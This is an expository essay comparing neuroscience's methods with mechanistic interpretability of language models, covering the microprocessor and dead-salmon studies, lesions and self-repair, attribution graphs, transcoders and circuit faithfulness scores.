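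Finally, they used *dimensionality reduction* to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six underlying signals, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared these with 25 signals that engineers know to be important. One matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both matches are real, but knowing that a chip has a clock explains little about how it computes.

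Almost all of these results were measured correctly. The tuning curves and rhythms are real regularities, but they have almost nothing to do with how the chip works. The lesions even pass Woodward's test for a cause, since disabling the transistor changes whether the game starts. But they don't show what the transistor does or how it fits with the other parts, which mechanists require of an explanation.

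### Was it a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some neuroscientists said they had thought of the same idea years earlier and others called it an attack on a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute thought the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain's responses vary, it has spare circuits that can stand in for damaged ones, and it rewires itself as it learns. One chip can run any number of programs, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the chip.

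Jonas and Kording point out that many of the chip's differences from a brain should have made it easier to understand, since it is small, has no randomness and is open to any experiment. That seems right about size and noise, but it is a weaker answer to the point about software. We wouldn't expect a general-purpose chip to contain a part for Donkey Kong, but a brain might well contain a part for recognising faces.

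Artificial networks are closer to brains than to chips on most of Sejnowski's points. Their weights are both the program and the machinery, and nobody designs them by hand. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that these similarities make them better than a microprocessor for testing neuroscience's methods. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network, but Lindsay considers this an advantage rather than a drawback, because researchers who know the answer can drift towards it without noticing. A method would instead pass if it led to a hypothesis about the network that new experiments confirmed.

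In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) objected instead that Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis about what the chip needed to do. Ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing is hardly behaviour, but they doubted that even a full recording of a real game would have helped without such a hypothesis. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with the game, noting where the figures appear, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then look for the parts of the chip that meet those needs. The neuroscientist David Marr had made a similar argument decades earlier. He distinguished the problem a system solves from the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, and he compared studying perception through neurons to studying flight through feathers.

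The barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark, is probably Krakauer and colleagues' best case. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to do this using the tiny difference between the sound's arrival times at the two ears. Each ear's signal travels along a series of delays, and detectors respond only when the two signals coincide, so the detector that responds indicates the direction. Researchers looked for delays and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain and largely confirmed the proposal. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine how recordings and anatomy alone could have led to it. They add that gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. So analysing the task suggests what to look for, but researchers still have to examine an animal's brain to find out which algorithm it uses.

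Jonas and Kording accept a good part of this. They think the lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that they never tried stimulation. A researcher could set a transistor's inputs and watch its output to learn what it does, then do the same for logic gates and then for an adder. This would work on a chip because it divides neatly into modules. Nobody knows whether brains or most trained networks do.

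According to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), AI researchers have mostly studied the physical parts and relatively neglected Marr's first level, the problem being solved. Before searching a language model for a deception circuit, for example, researchers would want to define lying in a way that applies to a model and specify when its behaviour counts as successful deception.

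### The salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). This method tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity in thousands of small cubes of tissue called *voxels*. The team showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. They alternated ten-second blocks of photographs with twelve seconds of rest and tested every voxel for a difference between the two.

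They called a voxel active if its difference had a p-value below 0.001, which means that a voxel with no real response would pass about once in a thousand tests. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. But the team had tested 8,064 voxels, so chance alone should produce about eight:

8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

If the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be

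1 − 0.999^8,064 ≈ 0.9997

Neighbouring voxels share noise, and researchers usually smooth the image, so false positives tend to clump. This makes sixteen less surprising, but it also means requiring several adjacent voxels gives little protection. A typical scan of about 130,000 voxels would produce around 130 false positives at the same threshold.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. A risk of 5 per cent over 8,064 tests requires a p-value below about 0.000006. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels are correlated, so the team used two other corrections. One limits the probability of any false positive, and the other limits the proportion of false positives among the results. With either correction, no voxel in the salmon counted as active, even when the team relaxed the limit to 25 per cent.

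When Bennett, Baird and colleagues wrote up the experiment for the *Journal of Serendipitous and Unexpected Results*, they also checked how common such corrections were. In 2008, 193 of 260 relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* made them. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers did. In Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher calls it "a dirty little secret" that many published findings in the field probably won't replicate.

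Searching a large network for a meaningful component can produce the same kind of false positives. If a sparse autoencoder has 100,000 features and a researcher looks for those that respond to flattery, about 100 will pass a significance threshold of 0.001 by chance. The network has no scanner noise, but the results still depend partly on which example sentences the researcher happened to choose. The dead fish also served as a control in which there was nothing to find, and interpretability researchers now use networks with random weights in a similar way.

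### Circular correlations and reverse inference

Correcting for the number of tests does not prevent a second error, which Edward Vul and colleagues described in 2009. Suppose a team scans 16 people and looks for voxels whose activity correlates with a personality score. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.74, where 1 is perfect, for its p-value to fall below 0.001. If the team picks the voxels that pass this threshold and then reports their correlation with the score, the reported correlation will be at least 0.74 even if there is no real relationship in any voxel. Bennett and colleagues call this the non-independence error. The team can avoid it by choosing the voxels with one half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half. A researcher who picks the parts of a network that matter most on one set of prompts should likewise measure their importance on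 different prompts.

Researchers can misinterpret even a real, properly measured brain response. *Growing Pain for fMRI* reports the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's criticism of *reverse inference*, in which researchers infer a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. His example is a well-known study of people thinking about moral dilemmas. Earlier work had linked some of the active regions to emotion and others to "rational" thought, so the researchers concluded that moral judgments involve both, to different degrees. This argument is weaker if the same regions are also active during other mental processes.

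Suppose that half of all tasks involve emotion, and that a certain brain region is active in 80 per cent of those. If the region is also active in 40 per cent of the other tasks, seeing it active raises the probability that emotion is involved from 50 per cent to only 67. If it is active in just 5 per cent of the others, the probability rises to 94. Researchers who study only emotional tasks can't tell which of these is the case.

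Krakauer and colleagues find a related mistake in research on mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers inferred that the watching monkey understands the other's intention, without a separate behavioural test of its understanding.

A researcher might find that a feature in a language model is active when the model writes lies, label the feature "deception", and conclude that the model is being deceptive whenever the feature is active. But the feature might be just as active when the model writes a crime novel or explains what fraud is. Goodfire's addition module is a milder case, because it is active for questions about weekdays as well as for sums.

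### Information that is present but unused

A probe could find the sign of the input in the two-neuron network, even though the output doesn't depend on the sign. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that the same thing happens in human brains and in much larger networks.

Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) found that the category of an object someone is looking at can be read from much of the visual system, but that only some of these signals predict how the person will categorise it. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that language models encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on. Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that a probe's accuracy does not reliably track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. This last finding is the most awkward for probing,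 because it suggests that probes aren't even a rough guide to which properties a model relies on most.

A property may be easy to read from a network that doesn't use it, either because it correlates with another property that the network does use or because nothing in training favored discarding it. To find out whether the network uses the information, Hu and colleagues recommend selectively removing or changing it and checking whether later computations change as expected.

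The same caution applies to selective neurons like those in Biderman and colleagues' example. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read task information when they leave out the selective neurons. But Bau and colleagues (2020) found some units in artificial networks that had a recognisable meaning and changed the network's behaviour when manipulated. So a neuron's selectivity is a reason to run an intervention, which is still needed to test whether the neuron affects behaviour.

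Showing that a system uses a signal is also not enough to explain how the system works. Jonas and Kording recovered the clock signal, which the chip does use, but they learned very little from it about how the chip computes.

### What damage can and can't show

Interventions show what the output depends on, but not what the damaged part was doing. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game. Nothing on the chip compensates for a broken transistor, so these transistors were necessary, but the experiment did not show what they did. Krakauer and colleagues observe that neuroscientists often describe these results with verbs like "underlies", "mediates" and "is involved in", which restate the causal result as though explaining it. Papers on neural networks use similar verbs.

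Even measuring how much a behavior depends on a brain region is hard, because the rest of the brain reacts when that region is disturbed. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a certain region immediately disrupts the bird's singing. When researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing deteriorates but then recovers. The silencing experiment alone would suggest that the region is indispensable for song. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the disruption of other circuits, which suddenly lose an input they normally receive.

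Benster describes a study of zebrafish larvae in which Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity tracked the fish's movements. The effects varied widely, and after damage to one area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. The area may normally restrain swimming, or the rest of the brain may have overreacted to its loss, and the lesion alone doesn't show which.

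Language models compensate too, within a single run and without further training. An *attention head* is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. When researchers ablate a head, later components partly make up for the loss, an effect called *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that the amount of repair varies from input to input. Suppose a head normally adds 2 points to the score of the correct next word, and later components add an extra 1.5 when it is ablated. The experimenter sees a drop of only 0.5 and may conclude that the head hardly matters. This is the opposite of the error in the finches, where the temporary intervention made a region look more important than it was.

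Researchers can hold the later components at their original values, which would reveal the full 2 points in this example. That measures the head's direct contribution, but it puts the network into a state that it might never reach by itself. Someone who wants to know what the head contributes in normal operation needs the 2, while someone who plans to delete the head needs the 0.5.

Comparing several interventions can show more than any one of them. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor-planning area show activity that predicts what it will do. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one half, and its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that either half can maintain the plan and that the connection between them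 lets one restore the other. Silencing only one half might have suggested that that half didn't matter much. The experiment was informative because different accounts of how the halves work together predicted different combinations of results.

### Which problems does full access remove?

Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued in the March 2021 essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that people who study artificial networks have a much easier job than neuroscientists. The essay lists six advantages. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise. They know which neurons are connected and how strongly. Image networks reuse the same neuron at every position in the picture, so there are far fewer to study. By Olah's count, early vision takes about 1,000 distinct neurons in the network InceptionV1 and about 150 million in a human brain.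 Researchers can also start with an image of random noise and adjust it until it strongly activates a chosen neuron, so whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron more active. They can remove neurons or rewrite connections at will. Finally, everyone can study exactly the same network, whereas each animal's brain is different and eventually dies. The essay also mentions that the experiments raise fewer moral concerns.

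According to an attendee's notes, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah made a similar argument to neuroscientists at that year's Cosyne conference, saying that if people can't work out language models, they probably can't work out brains either. The attendee recalled that a biologist could not understand a radio in 2002 and a neuroscientist could not understand a microprocessor in 2017. The notes give "maybe" as the answer to whether a neuroscientist can understand a chatbot.

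Full access to a network helps a great deal with the statistical errors. Researchers can easily test a surprising result on fresh inputs, so they have little excuse for a false positive like the dead salmon or for a circular correlation. Access also helps with reverse inference, because they can run the network on millions of texts to see what else activates a feature, although they will still miss any kind of text that nobody thought to include. They can also intervene easily and exactly, which lets them check whether a network uses the information a probe has found and measure how far the network repairs itself.

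Two of Olah's advantages look weaker now. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that images made to activate a neuron can be compelling but only loosely connected to the network's computation. Having few neurons to study also helps less under superposition.

The larger difficulty is that Jonas and Kording already had most of what is on the list. They had the complete wiring of a simulated chip that anyone can rerun, and they could record every transistor and damage any part. Biologists have also mapped every cell and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but Krakauer and colleagues still describe the understanding of its behaviour as frustratingly incomplete. Researchers could not get the concept of an adder, or even of an instruction, from the methods applied to the chip, and they can't get the corresponding concepts from full access to a language model either. They have to develop those concepts,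 possibly for operations that no engineer has needed to name.

Neuroscientists can attribute gaps in an explanation of brain activity to a region they didn't record or a chemical they didn't measure. Lindsay argues that people who study artificial networks have no unrecorded regions, so when they can't explain what a network does, either their methods are inadequate or the network has no simple explanation.

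## How can one test whether an explanation matches the computation?

Researchers with full access to a network can run almost any experiment on it, but they still have to decide which results would show that an explanation is true of it. The easiest test is to ask people whether the explanation makes sense, but this measures only plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. Comparing an explanation with the reasons a person would give doesn't test faithfulness either, since a model can reach its answers, right or wrong, in ways no person would. One of its examples is a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation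 of the prediction. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge will rely on it.

They also warned against treating users' better decisions as evidence that an explanation is faithful. A program meant to explain a model's answers could highlight random meaningful words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this program because they would trust the answers whose explanations look sensible. But the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

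### The dispute over attention

Many language models compute *attention weights*, which set how much each word contributes to a later step, and people often displayed these weights to explain a model's decision. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if this explanation were faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. But Jain and Wallace found that randomly shuffling the weights often had very little effect on the output.

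Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just the attention weights. They tried to train complete models that made the same predictions with very different attention. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), this was difficult, and success varied by task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also froze the attention weights a model had learned and used them in a simpler network. The learned weights improved its performance, whereas weights designed to mislead did poorly. On some datasets, though, a model that weighted every word equally did about as well as the original, so attention can't explain much there.

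The dispute also produced an example of an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people compared two versions of a model's attention. They preferred the trained version 34.7 per cent of the time and the untrained one 18.0 per cent, and the rest were ties. But a search through the words in order of their trained weights took about 17 tries to reach the word that most influenced the output, more than a search in random order.

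Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of this testing rested on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They also expected every method to fail a strict test, because an explanation leaves information out and so will fail to match the model on some inputs, which a determined critic can find. They proposed instead measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

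### Same outputs, different steps

An explanation can predict every output correctly and still describe the wrong computation, as two ways of sorting a list show. *Selection sort* finds the smallest number, swaps it into first place, and then does the same for the remaining places. *Bubble sort* goes along the list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until a full pass needs no swaps. Selection sort turns 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3 with one swap, while bubble sort goes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 first. Both sort every list correctly, so nobody can tell from the output which one was used.

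Suppose an explanation predicts a network's output E(x) and its intermediate values sᵢ(x) at each layer i, for inputs x in some range D. The explanation is behaviourally faithful to the extent that E(x) matches the network's actual output M(x). It is mechanistically faithful, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, to the extent that sᵢ(x) matches the actual activation aᵢ(x) at every layer.

Matching the intermediate values is a much harder test, but the result still depends on D. On the list 2, 1, 3, both sorting methods make the same single swap, so their intermediate states also match. An intervention can still distinguish them. Suppose we overwrite the list with 3, 2, 1 right after the swap. Bubble sort continues until the list is in order, ending with 1, 2, 3, but selection sort never returns to the first position, so it ends with 3, 1, 2.

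In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measure mechanistic faithfulness with interventions, making the same change to the network and to their model of it and comparing the effects.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

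Lindsey and colleagues first trained a *replacement model*, in which the 30 million features of a transcoder replace Claude's neurons. They then drew an *attribution graph* for the prompt, a diagram in which each node is an active feature and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another. They removed the less important parts and grouped related features by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". One path in the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with the features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this path.

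This was still only a hypothesis about Claude, because the graph describes the stand-in. The team tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude continued with something other than a capital.

In one test, researchers ran a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features that played the same role for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Claude output "Sacramento".

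This is strong evidence for an intermediate step. The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would have given Austin, and nothing in the prompt pointed to Sacramento. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats the experiment as the best available standard because the explanation and the test are separate. Claude itself produced the answer, and if the explanation had been wrong, the predicted answer would probably not have appeared.

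Some of the explanation still depends on the stand-in, because the "Texas" features belong to the transcoder. The swap shows that adding a certain pattern to Claude's activations acts like a change of state, but not that Claude's own layers build "Texas" out of those features. It also doesn't show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. To suppress features effectively, the team usually had to push them to a negative multiple of their normal value, not just to zero. Some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger push than the swap to California.

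Part of the confirmation is also nearly automatic. Suppose the graph has arrows from feature A to feature B and from B to C. Ameisen and colleagues point out that inhibiting A is almost certain to weaken B, because the experiment uses the same fixed connections they used to calculate the arrow. The real test is whether C and the final answer change as predicted. The answer "Sacramento" is therefore stronger evidence than the weakening of "Texas" after the team suppressed "Dallas".

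The same method gave a less clear result for 36 + 59. When the team suppressed the features for the final digit 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but Claude answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change and that the rough size of the sum would not, but it could not predict the new digit.

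Most prompts do not turn out as well as the Dallas prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes.

### What a stand-in model leaves out

Researchers use stand-ins for neurons because circuits are very hard to trace through the neurons themselves. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. They replaced a layer of neurons with a transcoder. The Dallas graph was built with a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

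If researchers simply run the transcoder in place of the neurons, small errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with a small 18-layer language model, and their largest transcoder chose the same next word fragment as the original model in about 50 per cent of cases. They tested only cases that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

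They therefore build a more exact stand-in for each prompt. They copy the original's attention patterns and, at every layer, add back whatever the transcoder missed. This *local* stand-in reproduces all the original's activations and outputs exactly, but only because of these corrections. On that prompt, it would meet both definitions above even if the transcoder had captured almost nothing.

Interventions are more informative because the corrections stay fixed while everything else changes. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the 18-layer model and its local stand-in, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a *cosine similarity* of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In later layers the effects differed greatly, especially in size. In another test, they ablated features on 20 prompts, and the effects on later features had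 a rank correlation of 0.72 with those the graphs predicted. Individual arrows and short paths in these graphs are therefore fairly reliable, but long chains need to be tested separately.

The copied and corrected parts can also contain what someone wants explained. When Claude refused a deliberately garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were corrections, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. In another case, Claude chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended. The graph led back to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how Claude identified that option. That step happens in the attention patterns, which the stand-in just copies.

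### A transcoder that memorised something the network had not

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can fail to match the computation even though it imitates only one layer at a time, and even with the absolute-value network. Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting, but the example is simple enough to follow by hand.

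The original layer applies that network to each number in a list x and returns the results as a list y. The transcoder learns from examples of x and y. In most examples each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. On this data the transcoder finds almost exactly the right features, a positive-side and a negative-side one for each input. Olah then repeats one particular example, so that it makes up 5 per cent of the data:

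p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The original layer handles p like any other input, and a faithful transcoder would need three active features for it. But training penalises the transcoder for having many features active. It can reduce the penalty by learning a new feature just for p:

y += p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Here p · x is the sum of the first three inputs, λ is a weight and b is a threshold. If λ = 1 and b = 2, then when x equals p the sum is 3, so the feature's value is 3 − 2 = 1 and it outputs exactly p. This one feature replaces the three ordinary features for those inputs, which shift so that they stay off for p.

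The transcoder gives the correct output for p, but it has memorised an example that has no special role in the original layer. We can detect this by lowering the first input slightly, from 1 to 0.9. The first three outputs of the original layer become 0.9, 1, 1. The inputs now sum to 2.9, so the memorising feature falls to 0.9 and, if the ordinary features remain off, the transcoder returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. In the transcoder, each of these three outputs depends on all three inputs.

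The transcoder needs repeated data to have something to memorise, and memorising it has no benefit unless training penalises active features. Olah varied the repetition and the penalty and found that their product determines how much the transcoder memorises. Both conditions are common, because real training text contains many repeated passages and researchers impose such a penalty to make transcoders readable. A language model may well have memorised some of those passages itself, in which case a memorising feature would be faithful. Examining the transcoder alone won't show whether the language model did so.

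Olah's repair uses the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two tables are

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | original 1, transcoder 1 | original 0, transcoder 1 | original 0, transcoder 1 |
| Output 2 | original 0, transcoder 1 | original 1, transcoder 1 | original 0, transcoder 1 |
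| Output 3 | original 0, transcoder 1 | original 0, transcoder 1 | original 1, transcoder 1 |

*Jacobian matching* adds the squared differences between the tables to the transcoder's training penalty:

‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

Six entries differ by 1, so the penalty here is 6. Calculating a full table for a large model would take far too much computation. Instead, one can multiply both tables by a random list of numbers v and compare the results, because the average of ‖J_original v − J_transcoder v‖² over suitable random lists equals the full penalty. If each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, the average in this example is again 6.

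Adding this penalty removed the memorising feature, although some ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't claim to have solved the problem for real models. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. Superposition also clutters the original's Jacobian, so a transcoder that matched it perfectly would copy that clutter into the explanation.

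### Scoring a circuit

For a whole task, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, researchers usually look for a circuit and give it a *faithfulness score*. They keep the circuit, ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the network's performance survives:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, M is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full network, and 0 means it performs no better than the fully ablated network.

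This is not a percentage, though it looks like one, and it depends heavily on what "ablated" means. Suppose the two-neuron absolute-value network receives only the inputs −2 and 6. The positive-side neuron takes the values 0 and 6 (mean 3), and the negative-side neuron takes the values 2 and 0 (mean 1). We can ablate a neuron by setting it to zero or to its mean. Let m be the output for x = 6.

If the proposed circuit is the positive-side neuron alone, the score with zero ablation is (6 − 0) ÷ (6 − 0) = 1. With mean ablation, the other neuron contributes 1, so the circuit outputs 7, and a network with both neurons ablated outputs 3 + 1 = 4. The score is then (7 − 4) ÷ (6 − 4) = 1.5. If the circuit is instead the negative-side neuron alone, the score is 0 with zero ablation and (3 − 4) ÷ (6 − 4) = −0.5 with mean ablation.

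| Proposed circuit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-side neuron | 1 | 1.5 |
| Negative-side neuron | 0 | −0.5 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation both have drawbacks. Zero may be a value that a component never takes in normal use, while the mean brings in information about other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for real circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method.

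Scores outside the range from 0 to 1 also occur in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports values from −0.47 to 1.25 for circuits in three families of language models. It also shows that a circuit can depend heavily on the examples used to find it. In one model, a circuit found on arithmetic prompts scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on *indirect object identification*, the task of working out which of two people receives something. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt scored 0.92 and 0.84. So a high score doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. A researcher who hadn't noticed that the prompts mixed two tasks could have mistaken this circuit for the mechanism for a single ability.

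The result of a test also depends on what is measured. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) studies how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mahale measured the model's score for Mary minus its score for John, which averaged 3.36 normally and −3.53 when the names in the prompt were swapped. Mahale then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the normal run into the swapped one. The most important head recovered 17.4 per cent of the difference, which would raise the average from −3.53 to about −2.33.

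The top six heads together recovered 61.4 per cent, but their *sufficiency* score was 100 per cent because it adds up their separate contributions and divides by the normal result of 3.36 instead of the full gap of 6.89. Ablating the six heads removed only 22 per cent of the normal result (their *comprehensiveness*). Mahale attributes the difference to backup heads, which fits the self-repair that others have found in language models.

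Six randomly chosen heads had lower sufficiency (46.7 per cent) but slightly higher comprehensiveness (28.8 per cent), which makes the circuit's scores harder to interpret. The harmonic mean of the two scores was 36.0 for the circuit and 35.6 for the random heads. This was a master's project with 50 prompts and one small model, but anyone who saw only the 100 per cent sufficiency score would have badly misjudged the circuit.

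Circuits that account for more of a model's behaviour have often been interpreted less completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes circuits of about 100 features that account for most of a small model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons are needed to account for half of it. The circuits that the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of 0.21.

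### Causal abstraction

A faithfulness score tests whether researchers have found the right components, but not whether they have correctly described what those components do. *Causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, tests the description. The researcher writes the explanation as a small program and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the program's output as the matching change in the network has on the network's output.

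The usual change is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with a prediction attached. The chosen part takes its value from one input, the source, while the rest of the network runs on another, the base. The same swap in the program predicts the output. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps for which the prediction is right:

accuracy = swaps where network and program agree ÷ all swaps tested

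Two explanations of the absolute-value network show why this is stricter than comparing outputs. According to the "sign" explanation, the negative-side neuron records whether x is negative, and the network then flips the sign of x if it is. According to the "negative part" explanation, that neuron holds the size of x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds this to the positive part. Both give the correct absolute value for every ordinary input. With the inputs −2 and 6, there are four possible swaps of the negative-side neuron:

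| Base | Source | Network's output | "Sign" prediction | "Negative part" prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | 8 | −6 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The "negative part" explanation is right about all four swaps. The "sign" explanation is right only about the two swaps that change nothing and wrong about the other two. This test therefore catches a mistake that a probe for the sign would miss.

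The Dallas experiment comes close to a single interchange intervention, with Dallas as the base, Oakland as the source and the state as the variable. To estimate an accuracy, researchers would have to repeat it for many pairs of cities and count both successes and failures. The result would depend on which pairs they chose, as it does in the table. It would also depend on how freely they could search for the part of the network that matches the variable, since a flexible enough search may let incompatible explanations pass the test.

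### How faithful are transcoder circuits in real models?

Other groups can now repeat the work on models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring language model internals, reports that several groups built their own versions of attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings. The findings are therefore unlikely to be specific to Anthropic's code or to Claude, but the new versions also rely on transcoders and could contain the same errors.

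Some stand-ins now match their originals' outputs very closely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the stand-in for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next word fragment as the original 98.7 per cent of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 50 per cent for the 18-layer model, because the rate of agreement depends on how predictable the test text is and whether the stand-in receives corrections. The paper concludes that a poor stand-in can't explain why a certain circuit seems to be missing from the small model. But agreement on outputs shows only behavioural faithfulness, and a stand-in could produce the same outputs without representing that circuit.

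In image models, accuracy depends heavily on how much of the network researchers replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only the late layers. It fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image, probably because the early layers' processing of small patches is hard to imitate.

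*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that cross-layer transcoders can leave out steps. It uses a small network built by hand, so the network's two steps are known. The network takes four true-or-false inputs. Its first layer compares them in pairs, and its second layer checks whether both pairs contain exactly one true value. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers perfectly without any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly.

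The penalty on active features encourages this, because letting an already active feature write to later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature in a later layer adds more. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case in a language model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an ordinary transcoder at each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through several layers, and the cross-layer version collapsed this into a much shorter path.

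This bias gives little reason to doubt the Dallas result, since it would tend to make the graph omit a step such as "Texas" rather than add a false one. The bias is a greater concern when a graph leads straight from the prompt to the answer, because the model may have taken steps in between.

Another approach is to split up the network's own weights instead of using a stand-in. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. They call the parts mechanistically faithful if, for each input, one can remove the unneeded ones in any combination without harming the output. Different combinations matter because the effects of parts can cancel out. If two supposedly unneeded parts add 5 and −5 to an output, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shows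 that it affects the output. Ten unneeded parts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and more if researchers also weaken parts without removing them. The team can't try them all, so during training it searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

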